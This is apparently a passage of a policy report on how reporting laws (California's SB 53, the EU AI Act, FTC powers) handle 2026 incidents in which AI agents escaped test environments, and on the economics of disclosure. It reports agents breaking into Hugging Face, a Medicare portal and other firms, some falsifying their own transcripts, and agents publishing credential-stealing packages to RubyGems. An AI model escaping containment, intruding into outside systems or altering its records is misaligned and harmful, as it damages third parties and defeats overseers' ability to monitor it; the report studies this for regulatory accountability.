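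This number is hard to interpret because some of the events came from tests resembling red-teaming, in which a company deliberately tries to make its model misbehave, and the sources did not say how many. Anthropic, for example, reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of experiments, but it had designed those tasks so that the model could not complete them without escaping. Companies also carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces a large count.

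### Did the law require anyone to report the Hugging Face breach?

Three of SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident clearly do not cover what happened at Hugging Face. The categories for compromised model weights and loss of control apply only if someone dies or is injured, and nobody was hurt. The category for catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks, but this one did far too little damage to qualify.

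The fourth category, on models that deceive their developers, leaves more room for argument. Some of the agents falsified their own transcripts. The law makes an exception for tests designed to provoke such deception, but OpenAI had designed this test to draw out hacking, so the exception does not obviously apply. The deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk. LawAI, a legal research institute, published proposed amendments to SB 53 alongside *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, and argues in them that a developer cannot make that judgement with confidence. Public data also do not confirm that OpenAI used enough computing power on the research model for it to count as a frontier model.

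California officials did not consider the breach reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

The legislature had deliberately narrowed the law before passing it. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), one change limited certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. The committee gave the reason as "to address opposition concerns".

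The New York and Illinois laws that take effect in January will not change the outcome, because they use essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that no escape so far has clearly met that definition. CNA explains that federal law does not require a company to disclose dangerous behaviour it discovers in testing unless the behaviour triggers another rule, such as those on data breaches or on events that matter to a listed company's investors.

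One federal bill would leave the same gap. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger. The bill would require reports of a loss of control only if it happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, and OpenAI's agents were in a structured test when they breached Hugging Face.

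#### The EU's disputed duty

OpenAI reported the breach to the EU, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. LawAI compares the breach with the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. Nobody died or suffered serious harm to their health. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and nothing on the public record suggests a sufficiently serious violation of fundamental rights. The remaining criterion is serious harm to property or the environment. In this part of the Act, "property" appears to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none.

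The opposing argument rests on the Commission's guidelines and the voluntary Code of Practice, which both extend the term to serious cybersecurity breaches. The guidelines give cyberattacks and the copying of model weights as examples. LawAI reads these examples as covering attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, because the guidelines also mention "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out. It finds this reading persuasive because the reporting duty is meant to keep the regulator informed about systemic risk. But neither document binds a court, and a company that wanted to report less could rely on the Act's own wording.

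The unreleased research model's role adds a second difficulty, because the Act applies most clearly to models on the EU market. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, helped bring the case under the Act because some of its agents took part in the attack. LawAI argues that once one covered model is involved, the report must describe every model that played a significant part. The regulator would have a much weaker claim if a breach involved only unreleased models.

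OpenAI's handling of another incident suggests that this uncertainty affects reporting in practice. In May its agents had flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. According to LawAI, the company did not report that incident to the AI Office and has not said whether it reported the Medicare breach.

The table extends these readings to the other cases. Only the California entry for Hugging Face rests on a public statement by the regulator.

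| Incident | Reportable under SB 53? | Reportable under the AI Act's own wording? | Reportable under the EU guidelines and Code? | Whom the company told before the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI, July) | No, according to Cal OES | Probably not | Probably | Hugging Face; the European Commission |
| Anthropic's test runs (three found in July) | No clear duty | Probably not | Arguable | The three organisations; the European Commission |
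| Medicare portal (OpenAI, June) | No clear duty | Probably not | Unclear, as it involved an internal model | Services Australia, after 84 days |
| Three companies (Google, May) | No clear duty | Probably not | Arguable, but Google has not named the model version | The three businesses; US federal authorities |
| RubyGems (OpenAI, May) | No clear duty | Probably not | Arguable | Not the AI Office |

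### Why rules based on harm miss near misses

Lawmakers have sensible reasons for tying reports to harm. A death or a billion dollars of damage is easy to recognise, and a company cannot easily deny it. Such a rule also keeps the number of reports low.

How much harm an escaped agent does depends partly on luck. OpenAI's agents were looking for test answers that happened to be on a platform for sharing models. The same failures would have let them out if the answers had been on a hospital's network. A regulator that hears only about cases like the hospital one misses the chance to act before serious harm occurs. In the Gemini case, the model stopped by itself, which is reassuring about that model, but the companies involved had still left a test connected to the internet by mistake. According to Anews, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 did not stop when it suspected that its target was real.

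Waiting for proof of harm also delays reports. OpenAI spent four weeks working out what its agent had done to the Medicare portal before it told the portal's owner, who was in a better position to check. Google said it hadn't told the public because there had been no harm, which is much the same test as California's.

### GovAI's recommendations, tested on the cases

On 18 September the research organisation GovAI published a policy brief by Zaheed Kara. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends seven changes to the state and EU rules:

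1. Make near misses reportable.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable attribution of agents, so that others can tell whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours, which shield companies from some penalties if they report early and candidly.
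7. Require developers to plan their fixes, check that they make them, and spread the lessons across the industry.

The first two would have made the most difference. The Hugging Face, Anthropic, Medicare and Gemini cases all began in a company's tests, and none is known to have injured anyone. OpenAI's timeline suggests how much warning a regulator might have had. If California's 15-day limit had applied to near misses, a report of what OpenAI's team saw around 26 May would have been due by about 10 June, four weeks before the agents began trying to reach Hugging Face. A report of the 27 June alert would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack, or on 30 June under New York's 72-hour limit.

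This assumes that the people who saw the warning signs would have recognised them as near misses. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time how significant the agents' messages were. LawAI's proposals for California would partly address this problem by making certain observable events reportable whether or not they cause harm, including a model getting round its developer's controls and an autonomous cyberattack by a model. An engineer can more easily tell whether an agent has reached the internet without permission than whether it has raised the risk of a catastrophe.

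Most of the other recommendations depend on the fifth, which is to keep data. Anthropic could find a January incident in August only because it still had the transcripts. Records are less useful if an agent can alter them, as the falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face case show. The seven recommendations do not require companies to search their records, so a company could keep everything and never look. LawAI would also require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they cannot avoid reporting incidents by failing to look for them.

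Better attribution would have helped Hugging Face, which spent several days investigating an attacker it could not identify. It might also have helped the owners of the German wiki, but it would have done less for Australia, whose systems did not detect the intrusion.

The cases also support GovAI's call for independent investigations, since OpenAI chose whether to let outside researchers examine the Hugging Face breach and agreed with them on what they would leave out. Sharing lessons could have prevented repeats of the fault that connected Irregular's tests to the internet, but only after somebody had found it. The January incident came first but was the last of Anthropic's four to come to light. Even then, Cal OES could not have warned other developers, because SB 53 allows it to share incident reports only with other parts of government. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach to California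 in August, the law would not have required the state to forward the report to the Australian government.

The evidence for a safe harbour is weaker. Companies came forward in July and August without one, although Google's silence suggests that a company is unlikely to do so voluntarily when it sees nothing to gain.

#### The cost of too many reports

Near-miss reporting could easily overwhelm the agencies that receive the reports. Read literally, a duty to report every time a model gets round its developer's controls would cover many of the tens of thousands of events that Mills described. If 20,000 of them reached a regulator and each took an hour to assess, the work would occupy about ten people for a year. Companies would also have a reason to run fewer difficult tests, since each one would produce more paperwork.

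Regulators could reduce the load by treating events differently according to where they happened. Developers could separately report each case in which an agent reached a system outside the test without permission, and do so within days. They could report the results of deliberate stress tests as totals, with the number of runs and a description of anything unexpected. All the cases in the table and the unauthorised internet access that OpenAI's team noticed in May would fall into the first group. Anthropic's 1.5% would fall into the second. Cases in which a model broke out of a test but stayed inside the company's network, as happened at OpenAI in early July, would be difficult to classify.

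Even when few reports arrive, someone needs to be ready to read them. Services Australia received only one email about one breach, but the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day and that also attracted hoaxes.

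## What can a regulator demand when a report falls short?

An incident report contains what the company knew and was willing to write down when it filed. A regulator that wants more needs the power to compel answers. The EU has the most complete set of such powers over AI models. The European Commission holds these powers and exercises them through the AI Office. They range from asking a formal question to ordering a model off the market.

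### How the EU's powers work

The AI Office has held technical compliance dialogues with providers since August 2025. The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, describes these talks as its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where they are not enough. The AI Act also allows a "structured dialogue" before each formal step. The AI Office decides whether to hold one, so a company cannot insist on talks to delay a request.

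Formal questioning starts with a request for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can demand the documentation the Act already requires a provider to keep, and any further information it needs to judge whether the provider complies. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the provider must supply, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply for it, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

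Article 91 applies only to providers of models, so the AI Office could not use it to question Irregular, the testing company whose environments were involved in several of the 2026 breaches. The article also does not specify how thoroughly a provider must search for the information requested. A provider that has never searched its logs can truthfully reply that it knows of no further incidents, and the text does not say whether the Commission can order a search.

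If the company's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself after consulting a board of member-state representatives. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate dangers at EU level, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. In that case, it does not have to show that the company's answers were insufficient. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing and request access through the model's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means", including source code.

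In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out what this access can include. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Access can extend to everything the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company turn off logging that would record what the evaluators do. A developer that could watch the tests would learn what the regulator was looking for and could prepare its next model accordingly.

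Finally, the Commission can require a provider to take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, take measures to reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page. If the provider offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to behave differently, without any finding that they broke the law.

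The first kind of measure in Article 93 enforces the general duties in Articles 53 and 54 on documentation, copyright and legal representation. Oddly, it does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties to assess systemic risk, secure the model and report serious incidents. The Commission would apparently have to evaluate a model and find a "serious and substantiated concern" before it could order the company to contain its test agents better. It can act faster in an emergency, because the July regulation allows interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears on first examination to have broken the Act.

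#### What a company risks by refusing, stalling or lying

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, this ceiling applies to a company that breaks the Act's substantive rules, ignores a request for information, supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, refuses access to a model, or fails to carry out a required measure. Article 101 contains no lower tier for refusing information or access, although Christoph gives one of 1% or €7.5 million. Mondaq attributes those figures to Article 99, which concerns AI systems and not the models underneath them. A lower fine for refusing information would give a company with a serious breach a reason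 to withhold it.

Article 101 does not mention late answers, though a provider that misses the deadline has, on an ordinary reading, failed to comply with the request. A provider can ask for more time if it gives its reasons before the deadline, and the Commission must then consider whether the delay would harm its investigation. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", which in other areas of EU law build up for each day of delay, but it sets no rate for them.

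To fine a company for a false answer, the Commission has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. Before imposing any fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response, which can be up to 50 pages long, excluding evidence. The company can then see the documents behind the findings, with other parties' business secrets removed. It can also challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

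#### What the AI Office cannot do

None of these articles lets the AI Office enter a model developer's offices. It does have that power over some AI systems, meaning products such as a chatbot that a company builds around a model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, which lawmakers added to the Act in 2026, AI Office officials can enter business premises, copy records, ask staff for explanations, seal rooms and order a company to retain data. These powers cover systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

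The AI Office might argue that an escaped agent, which combines a model with tools, was an AI system in this sense. Even then, its officials could enter only premises inside the EU, and OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their research in California. For models, Articles 91 to 93 do not allow the Commission to order a company to keep its records while the Commission decides what to ask. This gap may matter more than the lack of a power of entry, because an inspector who arrives after the company has deleted its transcripts will learn little.

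### The first requests

Until August 2026, the Commission had to rely on the companies' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no agreement on access. At that point, the British AI Security Institute had tested Mythos, but no EU body had. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access if needed once its powers took effect, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic later offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

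The Commission sent the first formal requests in August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman confirmed them on 26 August. In a press statement on 1 September, the Commission said it had sent requests to more than 30 companies but named none of them, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

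Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received one set of questions on safety, and about 20 received another on copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports her figures and adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. Mondaq reports more than 30 recipients for the copyright questions alone, but Virkkunen's numbers fit the Commission's own total better.

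The Commission sent the copyright requests to companies because they had not published the required summary of their training data and had stayed out of the informal talks. The safety requests went to the companies that the AI Office most needed to understand, including some it was already talking to. The Commission included guidance with the safety requests on how an external evaluation should work. It can use this guidance as a common standard for comparing the answers, but the companies can also see from it what a good answer looks like.

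#### Questions about the escapes

The August requests were about companies' general practices. Accounts differ on when the Commission first formally asked about the escaped agents. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* describes mid-October requests for details of the incidents, citing Euronews. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* also places the Commission's approach in October, citing unnamed sources. Virkkunen said on the record that the AI Office sent the incident-specific questions on Friday 6 November. The October reports may partly describe the August requests, since they list the same topics (security, external evaluation and monitoring).

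In November, four months after the Hugging Face breach, the AI Office asked basic questions about incidents: how many had occurred, which of them took place in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had been reporting incidents, but that the reports did not give an overall picture. Each report describes one event that the company has decided to treat as reportable. A regulator can use a request for information to ask for the total, including events the company did not report.

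The Commission received both companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, although the decision could be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of 5 December 2026, it had not announced proceedings, found a breach or imposed a fine.

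Some newspapers had been calling the requests an investigation since October. In law, proceedings are the step that can lead to a fine, and the Commission can use its other powers, such as asking for access to a model, without opening them. Opening proceedings would put public pressure on the two companies, but it would not entitle the AI Office to any information it cannot already demand.

Timing could also complicate a fine. When the Hugging Face breach happened, the duties on providers already applied, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. The July regulation lets it fine conduct up to five years old but does not specify whether that includes conduct from before August 2026. A misleading answer to the November questions would not raise this problem, so companies that hope to escape a fine for the breach itself still have good reason to describe it accurately.

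### Does the Act apply to a model that is still in testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic could make the more basic objection that the Act does not cover a company's own tests. Its scope provision applies to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The companies could also cite the Act's exclusion for pre-release research models, which gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024) traces to Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was a research model of this kind.

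A Commission official agreed with part of this. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the official says the Commission will not apply the rules during testing. But if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official says happened with Hugging Face, the Act applies.

Lawyers who disagree reply that the Act covers models on the market, and that a provider does not put a model on the market by losing control of it. Whether the Act applies depends on what the provider did with the model, rather than on where the damage falls, as the official suggests. The official's position would also produce strange results. A company would not need a risk assessment for a test unless the test went wrong, and would then be found to have needed one from the start. The AI Office would also have to know whether an incident had affected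 Europe before it could say whether the law applied, which may be one reason it asked the companies in November whether theirs had.

The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which, as KultureGeek notes, obliges providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks of developing them. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU, so both are providers whatever the status of any single research model. Bloomberg's sources describe a similar theory, under which the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Under this theory, the Commission has to show that the company mishandled a risk from developing a model the Act covers, but not that an escaped research model was itself on the market. That is easier in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI released one of the two models involved.

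The dispute affects what information the regulator can demand, as well as fines. A request under Article 91 must be necessary for assessing compliance with the Act. If the Act does not cover internal tests, a company could refuse to answer questions about them and defend its refusal in court. Both companies replied in November, so no judge has had to decide this. A provider with more to hide, or with no products in Europe, might refuse.

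### Forty people and ten companies

In a parliamentary answer before the powers took effect, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that more than 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. If the whole unit only read answers from the roughly ten companies that received safety questions, it would have about four people per company. But it also has to review the companies' frameworks and model reports, follow up incidents, and prepare any evaluation.

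The think tank Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, judged the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The two figures may not count the same jobs, but the gap is large. The 2026 amendments also gave the AI Office new work supervising AI systems, and it can recover the costs of that work from companies that break the rules. Articles 91 to 93 contain no similar provision for models, and the AI Office has no equivalent of the levy that will fund New York's regulator.

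Outside scientists can make up some of the shortfall. The AI Office can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But when it picks experts to evaluate a model, it must take into account any contract they have had with that or any other provider in at least the previous 12 months. The rule protects their independence, but it also counts against many of the people who know most about testing frontier models, because they learned by working for developers. Christoph describes the pool of qualified evaluators as even thinner than the AI Office's own staff.

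Employee-level access to a model is of little use to a regulator without staff who know how to use it. The AI Office will probably be able to use its strongest power only rarely and will otherwise have to rely on written answers.

### California goes to court

SB 53, California's reporting law, has no counterpart to Articles 91 and 92. After a developer files its short incident report, or decides that it need not file one, Cal OES has no power under the statute to demand the logs. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has used older law to get around this gap.

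Bonta announced an investigation of the Hugging Face breach in September 2026 and sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court in November. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the suit alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance (conduct that endangers the community at large) and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. Neither claim requires the kind of harm that SB 53 generally does, so Bonta could sue over a breach that Cal OES had considered below its reporting threshold.

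The state alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs that its agents were getting out, and meanwhile assured the public that it tested under strict controls. Bonta wants the court to impose civil penalties and order OpenAI to change its practices. Lecher reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that Bonta called the breach "only one of 80 known incidents" and said OpenAI had failed to provide detailed information on dozens of others.

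If the complaint about missing details means that OpenAI kept them from the public, the company may have broken no reporting rule, and the state would have to show that OpenAI's public statements misled people. If it means that OpenAI kept them from Bonta's investigators, he can use the suit to get them.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the breach to understand and address misaligned behaviour, and would continue to share information with the attorney general's office. He added that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. That objection has some merit, because Anthropic and Google also had models break into other companies' systems, but it does not address the allegation that OpenAI's staff had warnings in May and June and carried on.

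#### What discovery can bring out

Discovery is the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can make the other hand over evidence. In California, a party can demand any relevant material not protected by legal privilege, including emails, chat messages, logs and drafts. It can require the other side to answer written questions and can question employees in person, both under oath. It can also demand to inspect and test electronic records and to enter the other side's property. A judge can fine a party that holds back evidence, or in serious cases decide disputed facts against it.

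Some of this goes further than the AI Office's powers over models. An engineer advised on 27 June that a test need not stop, and Bonta's lawyers could ask that engineer what they knew at the time and whom they told. The lawyers could also subpoena Irregular or Hugging Face, although neither is a defendant. OpenAI has to preserve relevant evidence while the suit is pending. Internal messages can show whether a company misjudged a warning or chose to ignore it, but a written answer that lawyers have polished for a regulator seldom does.

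Discovery is a poor way to supervise an industry, though. It comes after the event and concerns one defendant. OpenAI can fight over the scope of each demand and ask the judge to dismiss the claims before trial. It can also keep conversations with its lawyers secret, and that protection could cover much of an internal inquiry that lawyers directed. The public may see little of what the state obtains, because judges routinely restrict access to trade secrets and security details, and the parties do not normally file everything they exchange. If the case settles, most of the material may never become public. The attorney general would still have read it, and could use what his office learned to advise the legislature on what SB 53 should require.

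#### The Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, can compel information without suing. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer questions about their business and conduct, even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, about chatbots that act as companions. When it does suspect unfair or deceptive conduct, it can issue a civil investigative demand for documents, written answers and sworn testimony. If the company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

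These powers apply to AI developers however much computing power they use, and the FTC does not have to prove injury to use them. It could order every large American developer to report how often its agents had left a test environment. The AI Office asked two of them a similar question in November. The FTC can publish a study based on the answers, but it may not reveal trade secrets. Unlike the AI Office, it has no statute that sets how safe developers' tests must be, so to punish a developer it would have to prove that the company deceived its customers or treated them unfairly.

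## Why would a company report something that hurts it?

OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and in November California sued it over the breach. Other developers will remember the suit when they decide whether to report incidents. Economists have studied such decisions since the early 1980s, mostly by looking at sellers who know something bad about a product. They found that companies sometimes reveal bad news even when no law requires it, but only under conditions that seldom hold for frontier AI. A legal duty to report helps if the company expects to be worse off hiding bad news than reporting it.

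### When silence counts as bad news

Economists call the optimistic argument "unravelling". Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated it with a seller of boxed apples. Each box holds up to 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many. The seller may leave the label vague or blank but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. If a label reads "at least six", a buyer should conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written seven. A buyer should assume that an unlabelled box is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and prints the true number.

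The same reasoning works for several companies. Suppose five AI developers have safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is the safest, and a regulator knows the five scores but not which developer has which. If all five keep quiet, the regulator treats each of them as average, a 3. The developers with 4 and 5 do better by publishing their scores. The regulator then knows that the silent developers average 2, so the developer with 3 publishes too. The remaining two average 1.5, so the developer with 2 publishes as well. Only the developer with 1 stays silent, and the regulator can infer its score from its silence.

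Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for what he called games of persuasion, and gave a regulated firm facing its regulator as an example. The regulator's best response is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that any information a company withholds is very unfavourable. Milgrom's result requires that communication costs nothing and that the regulator can detect any withholding.

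People are less sceptical than this in practice. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015), 324 people played a game much like the example above. One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it to the other, who had to guess the number. The guesser earned more for an accurate guess, and the first player earned more for a high guess. About 95% of players who drew a 4 or 5 revealed it, but most of those who drew a 2 hid it. Hiding a 2 earned them more, because the guessers assumed that hidden numbers were higher than they really were.

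The players had 45 rounds to learn, but they came to behave as the theory predicts only in the version where they learned the true number after every round. Giving them general statistics late in the session about how often people disclosed was not enough. An AI regulator rarely gets such prompt feedback. When a developer reports no incidents, the regulator may not find out for months, if ever, whether there were any.

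### Why the argument fails for frontier AI

Regulators usually cannot tell whether a silent developer is hiding something or has nothing to report. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) explain in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that this ambiguity stops the unravelling, because a company with bad news can pass for one that never measured its risks. Suppose ten developers have safety records rated from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Five have not measured their records, which average 3. The other five know theirs, which are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the developers that know they have a 1 or a 2 stay silent, the seven silent developers average (5 × 3 + 1 + 2) / 7, or about 2.6. A developer that knows it has a 3 still gains by publishing, but one that knows it has a 2 does better by staying silent, even if the regulator infers that average correctly.

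AI developers can plausibly plead ignorance, since Anthropic took seven months to find one of its own incidents.

Many claims about AI safety are also hard to check. Grossman's argument works for a diamond's weight, which anyone can measure, but not for a doctor who claims to be the best in the world at treating ulcers. A developer's claim that its model will not evade monitoring is closer to the doctor's. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, consider a regulator that can only give a model inputs and observe its outputs. The regulator has to judge the model from a limited sample, and a model that fails on one sample may pass on another. The researchers also prove that under some rules, a company with two models that each break the rule can pass by switching between them at random.

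Grossman argued that when buyers cannot check a product's quality, the seller can offer a warranty that pays out if the product breaks down, and buyers can be suspicious of a seller that refuses. But a warranty for buyers would not have covered the organisations that were broken into by escaped AI agents in 2026, because those organisations were not buying the models under test.

Disclosure can also hurt a company. A detailed account of a failure can help attackers, competitors and anyone considering a lawsuit. Jin and colleagues cite work by Grubb, who argued that a company may withhold even a favourable result because disclosing it would make silence about a later bad result look worse.

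Finally, buyers can refuse to pay for an unlabelled box they distrust, but a regulator often has no comparable response to a silent developer. Cal OES cannot punish a company just because it has filed no reports, and the European Commission needs evidence before it can impose a fine. The Commission does mildly discourage silence by warning that companies outside the Code of Practice may face more questions.

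### What developers disclose voluntarily

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have measured voluntary disclosure since 2023. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on 100 indicators, on topics such as training data, model design and what happens after release. In the latest edition, from December 2025, the 13 companies averaged 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

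Part of the fall comes from the scoring, because the researchers added indicators and made several existing ones stricter. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) therefore advises caution in comparing the two years. But companies also cooperated less. In 2024, 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, compared with 30% in 2025. All nine companies that the index scored in both years submitted reports in 2024, and all but Anthropic and Mistral did in 2025.

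Scores in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) range from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, this spread indicates that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on industry-wide incentives. Wan, Klyman and colleagues suggest that the large developers want to avoid very low scores but have little incentive to lead. Exame reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the ranking. OpenAI and Google scored nothing for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

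The index treats silence much as Grossman's buyers would, giving a company no points for information it withholds. Companies still leave many indicators blank, presumably because a low score loses them few sales. But companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclose much more. On the indicators about how they built their models, the four companies in this group averaged about five times as many points as the rest. Four companies are too few to prove much, but a plausible explanation is that business customers can ask questions before signing a contract and go elsewhere if the answers are poor.

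### Reporting under a legal duty

A legal duty to report makes silence risky because the company can be penalized for it. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, studied rules under which people report their own harmful acts, as companies do in environmental and safety regulation. Suppose a factory that hides a chemical spill has a 10% chance of paying a $1 million fine. Hiding the spill therefore costs it $100,000 on average. If the state fines factories only $90,000 when they report a spill, they will report, and the state still deters spills almost as well as before. Kaplow and Shavell find two advantages in self-reporting, which are that the state spends no money detecting the people who report and that those people face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

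The factory's only cost of reporting is the reduced fine. An AI developer may lose far more to lawsuits and departing customers than to the regulator. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a company *L* = $50 million in lawsuits and lost trust. If the company hides the incident, outsiders discover it with probability *p*, and the company then loses the same $50 million and pays a penalty *F* as well. The expected cost of hiding is *p*(*F* + *L*), so a company that cares only about money reports if

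*L* < *p*(*F* + *L*), which is the same as *p* > *L* / (*F* + *L*).

With California's maximum penalty of $1 million, *p* must exceed 50/51, or 98%, so the company will hide the incident unless discovery is almost certain. The EU's ceiling is 3% of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a company with an assumed turnover of $20 billion, so *p* needs to exceed only 50/650, or about 8%.

These thresholds are sensitive to the assumptions:

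- If a cover-up makes the public angrier and doubles the loss on discovery to $100 million, the California threshold falls to about 50%.
- If the company expects the EU to fine it $30 million instead of the maximum, the EU threshold rises to about 63%.
- If the company sees only an even chance that a court would agree it had a duty to report, the expected EU penalty halves to $300 million, and the threshold is about 14%.

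The third case is realistic, since lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. A large maximum fine has less effect when it is unclear whether a company has to report.

The calculation also leaves out California's confidentiality rules. These may reduce the cost of filing a report to well below $50 million, though a company cannot be sure its report will stay secret.

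The probability of discovery, *p*, is higher when an agent breaks into another company than when it escapes from a test but stays inside the developer's own network. Companies therefore have the least reason to report the internal near misses that GovAI wants the law to cover. Outside audits and employees who are willing to talk could raise *p* for these cases.

#### What a safe harbour changes

A safe harbour, by contrast, lowers the cost of reporting. Suppose $30 million of the company's $50 million loss would come from lawsuits and $20 million from lost trust. If a rule blocked lawsuits over incidents reported promptly and fully, a company that met those conditions would lose only $20 million. If a company hid an incident and was found out, it would still lose the full $50 million and pay the penalty as well.

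| Penalty for hiding the incident | Chance of discovery needed without a safe harbour | Chance needed with a safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California's maximum) | 98% | 39% |
| $3 million (New York and Illinois, repeat violation) | 94% | 38% |
| $600 million (EU maximum, at $20 billion turnover) | 8% | 3% |

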